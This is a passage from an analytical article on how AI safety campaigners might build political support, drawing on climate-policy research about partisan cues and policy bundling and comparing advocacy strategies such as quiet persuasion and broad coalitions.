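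The group should not repeat the water claim under any of these strategies. It should check the local figures first, because a claim that is exaggerated nationally may be true of a particular dry county. If the figures do not support the claim, the disclosure campaign is the best choice, since it helps even if the company moves to another town in the same state.

### Two warnings from climate policy

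De Simone told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change "at all costs". To study how that split developed, Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and compared it with party leaders' statements in the news. Democratic leaders' statements in favor of climate science tended to come before increases in Republican skepticism, while changes in opinion did not predict the statements, according to Big Think.

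Something else could have driven both, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. The results likewise suggested that hearing from the other party's politicians made some people more skeptical. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, the founder of the group Climate Outreach replied that oil companies and libertarian think tanks had also done much to spread denial.

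If AI follows the same pattern, Democrats could make Republicans less concerned about extinction just by championing the issue. This does not seem to have happened yet, as conservatives' concern barely changed between 2023 and 2026. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and will probably talk about AI much more, which will better test whether the pattern holds.

Allies' demands could also drive supporters away. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes tested this in experiments published in 2020. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* reports that adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionized clean energy jobs raised support for climate proposals by 6 to 14 percentage points. The gain came from Democrats, and Republican support did not change.

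Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, got a less encouraging result. In 2021 they randomly divided 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative, into five groups. One group rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The others rated the same policies with something added:

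| Added measure | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.27 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Social justice | −0.05* | 0.35 |
| A pause in new environmental regulations | −0.08* | 0.13* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw the climate policies alone. The pause in regulations narrowed the political gap because liberals liked the package less, not because conservatives liked it more. The redistribution group saw several measures, including a tax increase and public health insurance, so averaging could have hidden a benefit from union jobs alone.

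For AI, these results suggest that adding job protections to a safety bill would probably not reduce voter support, while adding measures on race or sex might lose conservatives, as happened in some state legislatures. Trading safety tests for a federal override of state AI laws might lose liberals and win few conservatives. But neither study was about AI, and surveys of voters don't measure what a union or a parents' group brings to a bill, such as lobbyists and members who call Congress.

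### What would favor each strategy

| Strategy | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion | Rules that experts win survive lobbying and a change of government | Companies weaken the rules whenever the public is not watching |
| Separate movement | People who join over extinction keep turning up, and legislators adopt their demand | Protests stay small, or members drift to other causes |
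| Broad coalition | People who join over bills or children come to support limits on powerful models | Partners accept a deal that drops those limits |
| Specific measures | A law passed for children or workers exposes a dangerous advanced model | Each partner's version of testing or reporting misses the other's danger |

Campaigners could collect some of this evidence cheaply, for instance by asking people who joined because of a data center what they want from AI law six months later. Congress may provide more evidence in early 2027. If it negotiates a bill that combines child safety, worker protection and tests for the most powerful models, campaigners can judge the broad coalition by whether unions and parents' groups object when someone offers to pass the bill without the tests.
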